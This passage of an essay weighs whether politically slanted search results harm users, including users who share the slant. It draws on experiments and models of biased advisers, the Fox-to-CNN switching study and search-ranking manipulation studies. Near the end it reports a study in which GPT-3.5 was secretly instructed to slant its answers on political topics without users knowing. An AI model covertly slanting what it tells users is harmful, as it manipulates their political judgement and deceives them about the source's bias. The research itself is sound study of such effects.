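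Search differs from Enke's task in ways that could make the harm to users smaller or larger. His source adapted to each participant's guess, which resembles a personalised engine, although an engine that shares a user's views would have the same effect on that user without personalisation. Search users can also consult other sources, which his participants could not do. But his participants knew the selection rule and how many numbers were missing. A person searching for "effects of rent control" usually doesn't know how the results were selected or how many were left out, and nothing on the page prompts her to ask.

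*Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs*, a review of the field by Brundage, Little and You (2024), describes a more lifelike experiment. Participants bet on whether a start-up company would succeed. Beforehand, they saw examples of successful companies whose founders had all graduated from college, or had all dropped out, and the experimenters told them the examples had been chosen this way. The examples had a large influence on the bets, though they should have had little.

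People are also not suspicious enough when someone chooses to withhold information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player decided whether to disclose a piece of information to another. Senders disclosed what was favourable to them and withheld what was not, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they received repeated feedback. This is more encouraging than Enke's result on feedback, and the amount of practice may matter. But a search user seldom gets such feedback. If the engine hides the tenant study before she votes on the rent cap, she may never learn that it existed.

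Users who share the operator's views may be less sceptical than other people about what the results leave out. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) reports an experiment with 464 participants in which a receiver had to guess a rank from 1 (best) to 5. A sender who knew the rank could be vague about it but could not lie. In the relevant treatments, the sender earned more if the receiver guessed a better rank than the true one, so a receiver who heard "between 1 and 3" should have assumed the worst and guessed 3. On a scale where 1 means always assuming the worst, receivers averaged about 0.58 when the rank had no particular meaning, and about 0.47 when it was their own rank in an intelligence test and the worst was unpleasant to believe.

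A user who supports the operator's side has a comparable motive. To correct for the missing pages, she has to assume that they count against her own opinion, which her political opponent would be glad to assume. If the finding carries over to politics, she is less likely than her opponent to correct for the slant. It may not carry over, since people may protect their belief in their own intelligence more strongly than their opinions on issues such as rent control.

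There is much less evidence from real politics. Brundage and colleagues find strong support for selection neglect in the laboratory but few, if any, direct tests of it outside. Testing it there is difficult mainly because a perfectly rational person can appear to neglect selection. A viewer who moves towards a biased channel's side after watching it may have ignored the bias. Or she may have known that the channel could be biased, but not how strongly, and made a reasonable but insufficient correction. The results of an experiment that paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN fit both explanations.

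This is a serious problem for a psychologist, but it matters less for the argument about search. In both versions the viewer ends up too close to the channel's side, so a hidden slant can mislead careful people as well as careless ones. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. A reminder to think about missing pages could help someone who has not thought of them, but a person who already suspects a slant needs to know how large it is.

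### Whether users can undo the change

A user who suspects that something is missing can look at the second page of results, rephrase her query, search for a newspaper by name or try another engine. She can also ask a chatbot for the best argument against her view. These steps take seconds, and they often let her find a page that the engine has demoted. A page that the engine has removed is harder to find, because she has to leave the engine and may not know what to look for elsewhere.

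How much a user is harmed depends mostly on whether she knows that the missing page exists. The campaigner knows that the opponent gave a speech, so if the transcript is missing from the first page of results, she will notice and keep looking, and will probably lose a few minutes. The landlord who wants the list of buildings under the new cap is in a similar position. The voter who is checking a rumour does not know whether there is anything to find, and a page of reassuring results gives him a reason to stop looking.

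This partly reverses the order of harm implied by the quality scores. Demotion lowered nDCG most when only one page answered the query, but in many such searches the user can tell that she hasn't found her answer. Demoting the tenant study lowered nDCG much less, yet a user who has just read a good survey that agrees with her has no reason to look for the study. The third premise is therefore weak for users looking for a particular page but strong for users trying to find out what is true, especially those who already agree with what they see.

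### Mill's argument

The worked example counts only right and wrong choices. If the voter is right about the rent cap, hiding the opposing reports does not lead her to a wrong choice and may save her from one. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that someone in her position still loses something: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that."

Mill's reason was that, on most subjects, having grounds for an opinion includes being able to answer the other side. A person who cannot answer the opposing arguments, or has never heard them, has no basis for preferring her own opinion, even if nobody could refute it. She might have held the opposite opinion in the same way if she had grown up in another family. Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side, but not for politics or morals.

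He also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them. Teachers on their own side tend to present the other case in an easily refuted form. By that standard, an AI-written answer that dismisses supporters of rent control in one sentence would not be enough.

One objection to Mill's argument is that nobody has time to study both sides of every question. People sensibly rely on doctors, engineers and economists without reading their opponents, and a voter may reasonably rely on experts about a rent cap. Mill's argument has little force for the man who wants cheering up. It is strongest for someone who wants to understand her opinion or defend it to others, and the campaigner needs to do both.

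Mill was also writing against the silencing of opinions by law and social pressure, whereas an engine that demotes a page leaves it on the web for anyone who looks for it. His argument also does not require equal numbers of pages for each side. In the five-page search for "effects of rent control", the tenant study would only need to stay where an interested reader would come across it.

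## When a like-minded source serves its reader better

Suppose a landlords' association that opposes almost every rent cap studies a new one and recommends voting for it. A voter who shares the association's outlook has good reason to change her mind, since the association probably wouldn't endorse a cap unless the case for it was unusually strong. She would learn very little from the same recommendation by a tenants' union that endorses nearly every cap. This is the main objection to the fourth premise, that a political ranking has no compensating benefit that users would choose. Some users might choose a source that shares their leanings, and they might be right to do so.

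In *The value of biased information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled people who want the best outcome but have imperfect knowledge and imperfect advice. He showed that a rational person should sometimes prefer advice biased toward her own view, even if it is no easier to get and she takes no pleasure in it. The economist Wing Suen argued in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (2004) that an adviser who recommends the alternative without strong evidence is not much use to someone with a strong opinion, because it takes strong evidence to change her mind. In *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), Myers applied Calvert's model to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers that a neutral adviser's warning would not.

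The objection depends on the advice being short. With unlimited time, the voter could read everything the association had read and draw her own conclusion. Search users often read very little. If they spend ten seconds on a results page, or read only the first sentence of an AI-written answer, they may take away little more than a yes or a no.

### Two summaries of the same evidence

Blackwell's result, that a degraded copy of a signal is never worth more than the original, doesn't rule out the objection. It compares a summary with the evidence behind it, but the voter is choosing between two summaries.

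Call voting against the cap option A and voting for it option B. Two advisers read the same studies, which can come out in three ways:

| What the studies show | How often, if B is right | How often, if A is right |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support for B | 25% | 5% |
| Weak support for B | 45% | 25% |
| Support for A | 30% | 70% |

Each adviser can say only "A" or "B". The neutral adviser says "B" whenever the studies support B at all, which happens 70% of the time if B is right and 30% if A is. The like-minded adviser leans towards A, as the voter does, and says "B" only when the studies strongly support it, which happens 25% of the time if B is right and 5% if A is.

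Both advisers discard information, but neither recommendation is a degraded version of the other. A person who hears only the neutral adviser's "B" cannot tell whether the evidence supports B strongly or weakly, so she cannot work out what the like-minded adviser would have said. If she hears only the like-minded adviser's "A", she cannot tell whether the evidence supports A or weakly supports B. Blackwell's result therefore implies that each adviser is better for some decision.

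In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a survey of economic theories of slanted news, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) explain the preference for a like-minded source as a form of delegation. A reader who acts on a one-word recommendation in effect lets the adviser decide for her, so she wants an adviser who would choose between "A" and "B" as she would after reading the studies herself.

### How much the voter gains

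Before hearing any advice, the voter thinks A has an 80% chance of being the right choice. Her estimate is accurate, so A is right in 80 of 100 such decisions. The neutral adviser says "B" in 38 of the 100, but A is still right in 24 of those 38, so she votes for A whatever he says. She is right in 80 cases, the same number as without his advice.

The like-minded adviser says "B" in only nine cases, and B is right in five of them, so now she should change her vote when he says "B". She is then right in the 76 cases where he correctly says "A" and the five where he correctly says "B", 81 in all. Reading the studies herself would also have given her 81, because weak support for B would not have changed her vote, so his summary left out nothing she could have used.

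One extra right choice in 100 is a small gain, and it depends on how firmly she holds her view:

| Prior for A | Right without advice | Right with the neutral adviser | Right with the like-minded adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 70 | 67 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 70 | 74 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

An undecided voter makes ten fewer right choices in 100 with the slanted adviser than with the neutral one. A voter with a prior of 0.6 makes three fewer, even though the adviser shares her leaning. The like-minded adviser is better only for priors between about 0.64 and 0.83, and its advantage peaks at four choices in 100. At 0.9, neither adviser can change the voter's mind, and she would need an even more partisan ally. So a user who agrees with an operator benefits from its slant only if the strength of her view roughly matches the strength of the slant.

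The gain could be larger with other numbers. If an ally said "B" in half of the cases where B was right and never when it was wrong, the voter with a prior of 0.8 would make 90 right choices in 100 instead of 80. Evidence about the effects of a rent cap is seldom that decisive, though, so a gain of a few choices in 100 seems more realistic.

The same reasoning applies to people who differ in values rather than beliefs. An undecided voter might think that wrongly adopting a cap is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. If she loses one point for a wrong rejection and four for a wrong adoption, then over 100 decisions she loses 50 points by always rejecting the cap, 75 by following the neutral adviser, and 47.5 by following the like-minded one. She has no facts wrong, so it is hard to object to her preference for an adviser who shares her caution.

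Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone point out that the case for a like-minded source is weaker when people's beliefs differ, because some of them must then be wrong. Suppose the voter is overconfident, and A is really right in only half of the decisions to which she gives a prior of 0.8. If she ignores the neutral adviser, she is right in 50 cases. Listening to the ally raises that to 60, but following the neutral adviser would have raised it to 70. So the ally helps her only because she would have ignored the neutral adviser's better advice. In the survey's model of competing news outlets, slanted news likewise attracts people who would otherwise have read none, but its readers get less accurate news than they would from a neutral outlet.

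### When an operator does what the ally does not

The like-minded adviser is useful because he sometimes says "B". If he never did, the voter would be back to 80 right choices. If an operator let through only half of his "B" recommendations, the voter would make 80.5 right choices. The strength of the contrary evidence that gets through also matters. An engine that hid the strong support for B and showed only the weak support would leave her at 80, because weak support never changes her vote.

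An engine whose owner opposed rent control would behave like the adviser only if it put a pro-control study near the top whenever the study was strong enough to sway an opponent of rent control. Favouring the operator's views usually pushes that study down. An operator could in principle hold opposing pages to a higher standard and still prominently show those that met it. A user can therefore check whether an engine is her ally in Calvert's sense by looking for times when it puts a strong opposing page first.

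To benefit, the voter also has to know about the slant. If she mistakes the like-minded adviser for a neutral one, she treats his "B" as weak evidence and keeps her vote. She is still right in 80 cases, so she gains nothing. When he says "A", she thinks she is 90% likely to be right, but the true figure is 84%. An operator that hides its slant therefore removes the benefit, even if the slant is exactly the right strength, and leaves the user overconfident.

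Whether a like-minded source serves a reader better can depend on how the source is biased. In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) distinguished bias by commission, in which a source may give a false report, from bias by omission, in which it may fail to report what it knows. In their setting, a person should choose the source that leans towards her prior belief when the bias is by commission, and one that leans against it when the bias is by omission.

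An example shows the reason for the reversal. Suppose an A-leaning website publishes proof of A in 80% of the cases where A is right, proof of B in 60% of the cases where B is right, and otherwise nothing. A B-leaning site has these percentages reversed. The voter with a prior of 0.8 that A is right will choose A unless she sees proof of B, so proof of A never changes her choice. In 100 cases, she expects B to be right in 20. The A-leaning site publishes proof of B in 12 of those and the B-leaning site in 16, so she chooses correctly in 92 cases with the A-leaning site and 96 with the B-leaning one. A search engine that removes pages is also biased by omission, so if the slant takes this form, the model implies that an engine slanted against her views serves her better.

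Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone distinguish unavoidable selection, which Blackwell's comparison usually cannot rank, from needless omission, which can only make a source less informative. Search results can involve both. The first page has room for about ten links, so the operator has to leave most pages out. Picking ten pages from ten thousand on a broad question is therefore unavoidable selection. But removing the only page that lists the buildings under a new cap, when there is space to show it, is needless omission.

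People are also poor at judging which kind of source they need. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, participants guessed which of two colours a computer had drawn. They knew the odds, and before guessing they chose between two sources with opposite biases, whose rules they could see. Those who picked the better source improved their guesses about seven times as much as those who picked the worse one. Yet as many participants consistently chose the source biased towards their prior as consistently chose the better one. They had no political attachment to the colours, and survey answers suggest that those who favoured the like-minded source thought this was a good strategy. Montanari and Nunnari (2023) found a different mistake. Their participants tended to choose the more reliable of two sources even when their prior was so strong that the other source was more informative. A user's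 liking for an engine that agrees with her is therefore weak evidence that it serves her better.

A like-minded source can also lose its advantage when the reader has other information. Lorenzo Vidal and Richter (2024), in *Optimal News Bias with External Information*, give the example of Ann, who thinks there is a 60% chance that the left-wing policy is correct. She can consult a left-biased source, which is right 80% of the time when the left policy is correct and 50% of the time when the right one is, or a right-biased source with those figures reversed. If she has no other information, she should choose the left-biased source, which would make her right 68% of the time, compared with 62% for the right-biased one. But if she expects a friend to pass on a separate report from a right-biased source, she should choose a right-biased source herself, which would make her right 70.6% of the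 time rather than 70%. If the friend's report is left-biased, she has a stronger reason to choose the right-biased source, because it raises her chance of being right from 68.4% to 70%. Lorenzo Vidal and Richter find that extremely certain readers are indifferent between the sources, while readers who are a little less certain still do best with a like-minded one. Most search users also hear about politics from other people, so a model of someone who consults a single source probably overstates the value of a like-minded one.

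### Effort, competence and honesty

So far the adviser has already had the evidence. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) studied an adviser who has to find it. He and the decision-maker want the same outcome but may start with different beliefs. He decides how much of his own effort to put into investigating, and can then hide what he finds but cannot falsify it.

If an adviser's effort were fixed, the decision-maker would do best with one who agreed with her, because he would have no reason to hide evidence. But an adviser who disagrees has two reasons to work harder. He expects evidence to persuade her, and he knows that if he presents none, she will suspect him of hiding something and move further from his view. Che and Kartik find that she should choose an adviser whose opinion differs at least slightly from hers. A tiny disagreement gives him hardly any reason to hide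 evidence, and the extra effort it produces is worth more than what he hides.

*When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares a conformist expert, who leans towards what the decision-maker would do without advice, with a contrarian, who leans against it. If the expert can acquire only coarse information, the contrarian gathers more of it on average and is the better choice. If the expert already knows everything, or can learn fine details easily, which expert is better depends on which outcomes are likely, and it is sometimes the conformist.

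These models fit a search engine less well than a human adviser, because an engineer's disagreement with the user does not make Google's crawler search more thoroughly. They fit the people who write the pages better. A tenants' union has a strong motive to find buildings where landlords broke the rules, while a landlords' association has little reason to look for them. An engine that ranks the union's pages lower for their politics therefore makes it harder to find work that nobody on the user's side was likely to do.

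A reader may also have to choose between a source that shares her views and one that is better informed. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a less well-informed political ally, an expert whose views are further from hers, or both, at a cost for each. If both advisers' views are close enough to hers, she should consult both. As the expert's views move away from hers, she should at some point dismiss the ally and keep the expert. She should go back to the ally only when the expert's views are further away still.

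Dismissing a loyal adviser can help the leader because it can remove the other expert's reason to lie. Say the expert wants the policy set 0.1 higher than the leader does. If he is the only adviser and a false report would raise the policy by 0.25, it would end up 0.15 above what he wants. Telling the truth leaves it only 0.1 below, so he tells the truth. When the loyal adviser also reports, each report moves the leader's decision less. If the lie now raises the policy by only 0.15, it ends up 0.05 above what the expert wants, so he lies because that gets him closer than the truth would.

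A user choosing between search engines also has to weigh shared political views against quality. Unlike advisers in a negotiation, an engine does not change its results because she also uses another one. An engine with a large index and a moderate slant against her views may serve her better than a like-minded one that indexes fewer pages. The like-minded engine is the better choice only if the other's slant is severe or the two are otherwise about equally good.

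### How trust in an ally can go wrong

Suen concluded that people who prefer like-minded advisers mostly hear what they already believe, which strengthens their beliefs and can polarise opinion. They also take longer to learn the truth, and may never learn it if information is costly.

Suppose B is right. The like-minded adviser still says "A" three times out of four, and each time the voter becomes surer of the wrong answer. One "A" raises her confidence in A from 80% to 84%. If a second, independent report from the same adviser then says "B", she still thinks A is very slightly more likely, so a single "B" no longer changes her vote, as it would have at the start. If reports took no time to get, she could keep collecting them and would eventually find out that B was right, although she would need about a third fewer reports from the neutral adviser. But if each one takes time, she may reasonably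 stop after the first, since the next one cannot change her vote.

The example also assumes that she knows how reliable each adviser is. In practice people have to work that out, and *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows how a small bias can make their judgments badly wrong. In the paper's model, people judge a source by how well its reports match their own reasoning about the same questions. That reasoning is noisy and may have a slight political bias, but they are certain it is unbiased.

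Suppose a woman's hunches about political facts are right 55 times in 100. She would then agree with a perfectly accurate newspaper 55 times in 100. If her hunches also match her party's line 55 times in 100, on questions where the line has no connection with the truth, she would agree just as often with a newspaper that prints only the party line. If they matched the line 57 times, she would trust the party newspaper more. The less she can find out for herself, the less bias it takes to mislead her.

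People in the model can come to trust unreliable like-minded sources more than accurate neutral ones, and to overrate their own judgement. This can happen even if they learn almost rationally and aren't seeking to confirm their beliefs. Reading a wider range of sources sometimes helps, but it may make no difference or make the problem worse, because they judge everything they read by the same biased standard.

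This result is theoretical, and Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang did not test it on search users. It weakens the case for letting people find a useful ally by experience. Calvert's ally is useful because its "no" is reliable, but a user who rates sources by how often they agree with her is unlikely to notice if one never says "no".

### Enjoying agreement

A like-minded user may simply enjoy the results more. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, built a model of newspapers in which readers dislike slant, because it costs them time and effort to work out the truth, but also dislike news that conflicts with their beliefs. If *w* is the weight a reader gives to hearing agreeable news and *c* is her dislike of slant, the newspaper that suits her best reports

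news = (*w* × her belief + *c* × the data) / (*w* + *c*)

Suppose a reader believes that a rent cap reduces new building by 10%, but the data show a fall of 2%. The model measures her displeasure with a report by squaring its distance from her belief and its distance from the data, then adding the two with weights. If the weights are equal, her favourite newspaper will give the impression that the fall was 6%. That report is 4 points from her belief and 4 from the data, so her displeasure is 32. An accurate report is 8 points from her belief, so her displeasure would be 64. When every reader shares her belief, competition between two newspapers lowers the price but makes neither more accurate.

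People read about politics partly for pleasure, and it would be condescending to ignore that benefit. Someone who searches for good news about their party after a bad week gets what they wanted from a like-minded source. Readers whose minds are made up lose the least from the slant, because seeing a single hidden report would not have changed their choice.

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, however, readers know roughly how a newspaper slants its stories before they buy it, so they can decide whether the entertainment is worth the inaccuracy. A user who does not know that a search engine is slanted has not made that decision. Other people also bear some of the harm from the inaccuracy. If she votes on the rent cap after reading a slanted account, the result affects her neighbours too, and her enjoyment does not make up for their loss.

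Mullainathan and Shleifer also describe a "conscientious reader", who reads both newspapers. In their model, newspapers slant by leaving facts out. If one omits facts that favour the left and the other omits facts that favour the right, she can combine them and recover all the facts. If both lean the same way, the more slanted one adds nothing to the other. So even a strongly slanted source does little harm to someone who also reads its opposite. This is somewhat reassuring in a newspaper market with rivals on both sides, but less so when most people in a country use one search engine, or when they do not know which way it leans and so cannot pick its opposite.

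### Slant that users choose for themselves

Some search engines let users add their own slant. Brave Search, which has its own index, does this through a feature called Goggles. According to Brave's *Goggles* help page, a Goggle is a set of rules and filters that reorders the results, and anyone can write one, share it or apply somebody else's. Brave's *How do I use Goggles?* states that the default ranking has no hidden algorithm that favours any political leaning. The *Goggles* page makes a weaker claim. It states that Brave has no editorial bias but that every search engine has some bias from its data and algorithms, and it presents Goggles as a way to counter this. When a user complained on Brave's forum about liberal results, the company replied that anyone could use a Goggle to add their own bias, in any direction.

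Google offers a milder version, Preferred Sources, which lets people pick outlets they want to see more often in Top Stories, the news box on the results page. By April 2026 users had picked more than 200,000 different sites, according to Google's *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026). Google's *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* reports that content from other sites still appears and that more than half of the early users chose four or more sources. These figures do not show how many people chose outlets for their politics, since a reader might pick a local newspaper because it covers her town.

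A Goggle that puts landlord-friendly pages first could produce the same list as an engine whose owner dislikes rent control, but the Goggle's user knows that the list is slanted and in which direction, so she can give the right weight to an opposing page that appears in spite of the slant. She can turn the Goggle on when preparing a speech and off when deciding how to vote. In the example with the two advisers, the user could look for a Goggle that matched her own threshold, while an undecided user of the same engine could keep the neutral ranking.

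Calvert's argument shows that a rational person can want slanted advice, but the right slant depends on her prior beliefs and on what she cares about. An operator that gives everyone its own slant knows neither, so the argument is a better defence of Goggles, or of openly political personalisation, than of results slanted toward the operator's own views.

A slant that users choose for themselves may still serve them badly. The experiment with the two colours suggests that many people would pick the Goggle that agrees with them even when another would inform them better. Few users are likely to read the rules of a Goggle someone else wrote, and its author can change those rules later. A Goggle can also raise a page that Brave's default ranking pushed down, but it cannot add one that Brave has not indexed.

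## What experiments show about people who receive slanted information

An experiment can support the claim that slant harms like-minded users only if it includes people who already agree with the source and measures whether they end up worse informed, or worse at what they set out to do. Measuring a change of opinion is not enough, because people can change their minds for good or bad reasons. Two political scientists have tested what happens when some regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American cable channel, switch to another source. These viewers had chosen a channel that shares their views, just as a user who turns on a Goggle knowingly chooses slanted results.

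### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN, a rival channel that was much more critical of President Trump, for four weeks before the 2020 presidential election. As they explained in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. Volunteers named up to seven prime-time hours when they would be willing to watch CNN, and the researchers randomly chose households to receive $15 an hour for doing so. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 of the 763 participants were in the paid group, which watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. They had to pass quizzes about the programmes to collect the money, and on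 average they got 12.4 of 15 questions right.

The sample suits the question because nearly everyone in it agreed with Fox. According to the researchers' figures, quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, 92% called themselves Republicans and the average participant reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week. The 459 people who kept their usual viewing habits were therefore like-minded users of a slanted source, and the paid group gives some idea of what those 459 would have believed with a different source.

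Some of the differences concerned checkable facts. Yglesias reports in *What if Fox News viewers watch CNN?* that switchers were more likely to know that Trump had not met the family of Jacob Blake, whom police in Wisconsin had shot. They were also more likely to have heard the journalist Bob Woodward's report that Trump knew early on how deadly the coronavirus was. They were six percentage points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better than the United States, and five points more likely to believe that people suffer from long COVID. Aguiar (2022) adds in *United Facts of America* that switchers knew more about Trump's own positions. This is probably the most useful finding for the argument that slanted information harms the people who receive it, since Trump's supporters had good reason to want to know his positions.

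Other differences were in opinions or predictions, which are harder to count as a gain or a loss. Switchers were seven points more likely to support voting by mail, and 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police if Joe Biden won. They remained very conservative. Only 24% supported voting by mail, and 46% still believed that Biden's supporters were happy when police officers were shot.

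Their party identification and their attitudes to race, climate change and policing hardly changed. Their rating of Trump fell by three points on a "feeling thermometer", which measures warmth towards a person, but Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted. In this respect they resemble the most firmly convinced voter in the rent-cap example. Watching Fox would have done them little harm if voting had been the only decision that mattered to them, but people use political news for other decisions too. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that switchers were less likely to believe the Trump campaign was taking significant precautions against the virus at its rallies, which would have mattered to a supporter deciding whether to attend one.

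Broockman and Kalla attribute the results to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a network chooses what to report based on whether it helps the network's side, so its viewers learn a biased set of facts. During the experiment, CNN devoted 21,244 words to Trump's failures to protect people from the virus, while Fox devoted 2,086. CNN devoted 10,251 words to the severity of the disease, and Fox 709. A search engine that removes or demotes pages works in a similar way, because neither it nor the network has to publish anything false.

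The researchers also describe a harm to supporters that does not depend on any single decision. If voters never hear about their own side's mistakes, they cannot punish their politicians for them, and those politicians have less reason to work hard. A Trump supporter who wanted the pandemic handled well would then be worse off even if nothing could have persuaded her to vote for Biden. The experiment did not measure this effect on politicians, so it is an inference, though a sensible one.

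CNN filtered its coverage as well. In CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), Kalla said Fox had covered the Abraham Accords, a set of agreements between Israel and Arab states, about fifteen times as much as CNN. On stories that Fox mainly covered, switchers learned less of the information that flattered conservatives, so switching created some gaps in their knowledge while filling others. Broockman and Kalla do not assume either network is more objective. Because their experiment compares two slanted sources, it shows that a like-minded source left its audience unaware of things another source would have told them, but not how much they would have known with an unslanted one.

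After the switch, the viewers disagreed more strongly with the statement that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad, though the difference was small (0.20 standard deviations). This suggests that some loyal viewers had underestimated how much Fox left out, as selection neglect would predict, but hearing CNN's view of Fox could have had the same effect. The viewers' opinion of CNN did not improve.

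About two months after the payments stopped, most of the viewers had gone back to Fox and their opinions had largely returned to where they started. Kalla called the later data inconclusive. The return to Fox somewhat supports the objection that like-minded users get what they want, since these viewers tried an alternative and did not keep it. But the alternative was a channel slanted against their views, so their choice is only weak evidence about whether they would have preferred a fairer source to Fox.

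The experiment has other limits. Broockman and Kalla had enough money to test switching in only one direction, and they chose to move Fox viewers to CNN because a Republican was president. The results may not hold for people who would refuse to watch a rival channel even if paid. Participants could still watch Fox, which could have reduced the effects, while the quizzes probably made them watch CNN more closely than ordinary viewers would. Television also differs from search. Aguiar reports research by David Rothschild of Microsoft, who found that people stay in partisan television audiences month after month but move in and out of online ones. Television viewers also see whatever the channel broadcasts, whereas a search user who has heard of Jacob Blake can look him up by name.

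### Search results in a different order

The best-known experiments on slanted search results are five that the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), with 4,556 undecided participants in the United States and India. They concluded that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more.

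Epstein (2023) reprinted the full paper in testimony to the US Senate. In the first four experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, rivals in Australia's 2010 election. Most participants knew almost nothing about either candidate. They read short biographies, stated a preference, spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine, and then stated a preference again. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, listed six to a page of results. One group saw pages favouring Gillard first and those favouring Abbott last, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

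The reported percentage is the percentage increase in the number of people who chose the candidate their ranking favoured. In the first experiment, 8 of the 34 people in the Gillard group preferred her before searching and 22 did afterwards. In the Abbott group, the number who preferred him rose from 23 to 24. Across both groups, the total rose from 31 to 46, an increase of 15, or 48.4%. That increase equals 22% of the 68 people in the two groups.

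| Experiment | People who saw slanted rankings | Reported rise | Net gain as a share of those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 48.4% | 22% |
| San Diego, one opposing page in fourth place | 68 | 63.3% | 28% |
| San Diego, one opposing page in third place | 68 | 36.7% | 16% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 37.1% | 19% |
| India, during the 2014 election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 4% |

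The large online experiment gives the clearest evidence because it had 700 people in each group. After searching, 70% of the Gillard group preferred Gillard, compared with 54% of the control group and 33% of the Abbott group. All three groups' search results listed the same pages, so the order of the results caused these differences.

In India, where participants knew the three candidates well, the effect was much smaller. The number who preferred the candidate their ranking favoured rose from 728 to 805. Epstein and Robertson left out 56 people who moved away from that candidate, which turned a gain of 77 on 728 into a gain of 133 on 672, or 19.8%. That figure is the likely source of "20% or more". They argued that a company able to personalise its results would not show slanted rankings to people who react against them. They may be right, but the company would have to identify those people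 in advance, and the researchers identified them only afterwards.

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig criticises the measure itself in *Watching the watchers*. She points out that it adds up gains for rival candidates, although a real operator would favour only one, and that it can exceed 100% with three candidates. She estimates the effect in India at 2% to 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. She also rejects Epstein and Robertson's formula for the largest winning margin a search engine could control, which multiplies the reported percentage by the shares of voters who are online and undecided. I think she is right that the percentage is not the share of voters who can be swayed. But in an even race between two candidates, each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes, so the formula gives roughly the right margin if undecided voters behave as they did in the experiment.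 With three candidates, the formula overestimates the margin.

It is much more doubtful whether voters would behave that way. In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung accepted that the effect was real, since all 60 comparisons they counted went in the predicted direction, but doubted that it showed much about elections. Participants gave an opinion, read what the researchers gave them and immediately gave an opinion again, so they may have assumed that they were supposed to update it. The rankings were also far more lopsided than real ones, with nothing strongly favouring the other candidate until the fourth or fifth page. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a congressional committee that the company had investigated the findings and found the methodology flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist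 claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019).

These results do not show whether slant harms people who agree with it. Epstein and Robertson did not test whether participants became better or worse informed, and there was no correct choice between Gillard and Abbott. A participant whom the ranking moved towards Gillard might have chosen her after reading every page. The Indian experiment gives some evidence about like-minded users, because the 56 people whom the researchers excluded had all started on the side their ranking favoured. About one in 13 of the people who began on that side left it. The researchers suggest that these people were reacting against the slant or sympathised with an underdog. But the experiment had no control group, so they might have changed their minds after reading any results.

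The experiments offer more support for the premise that users cannot see or undo the change. In the San Diego experiment that put an opposing page in third place, no participant's comments showed awareness of the slant. Participants also spent most of their time on the first page of results, so they often didn't read the lower-ranked pages, even though these were available.

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues tested warnings on 3,600 people in a follow-up, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017). This time the search results were about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election. Without a warning, the reported rise was 39.0%. A banner saying which candidate the ranking favoured reduced it to 22.1%, and adding a label beside every result reduced it to 13.8%. People who saw the labels also spent more time on lower-ranked pages. Only alternating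 the results, one for Cameron and then one for Miliband, prevented the effect altogether.

Noticing the slant without help did not protect people. In the group with no warning, the rise was 67.9% among those whose comments showed they had noticed the slant and 36.8% among the rest. The researchers could not assign people to notice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and their method probably missed some who noticed but did not say so. Still, a warning seems to work better than relying on users to spot the slant themselves. But even labelling every result removed only part of the effect, although no page was missing. The voter in the rent-cap example, by contrast, lost nothing once she could interpret each gap.

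*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication from 2024, counts many earlier full or partial replications. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, from 2025, examines whether shifts in opinion grow when people see similarly biased content several times. Larger or longer-lasting shifts would matter a great deal for elections, but they would not by themselves show that the search results served users worse.

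### Chatbots that agree with the user

One experiment with chatbots directly tested people whose politics matched the source, along with people whose politics did not. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old, hidden instructions to have a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. Participants knew they were talking to an AI model but not that it might be biased.

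In one task, participants gave their opinion of two obscure topics, discussed each with the chatbot and gave their opinion again. One topic was something conservatives typically support, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and the other was something liberals typically support, such as multifamily housing. Most people used the chatbot much like a search engine, and about 81% of opening questions just asked what the topic was.

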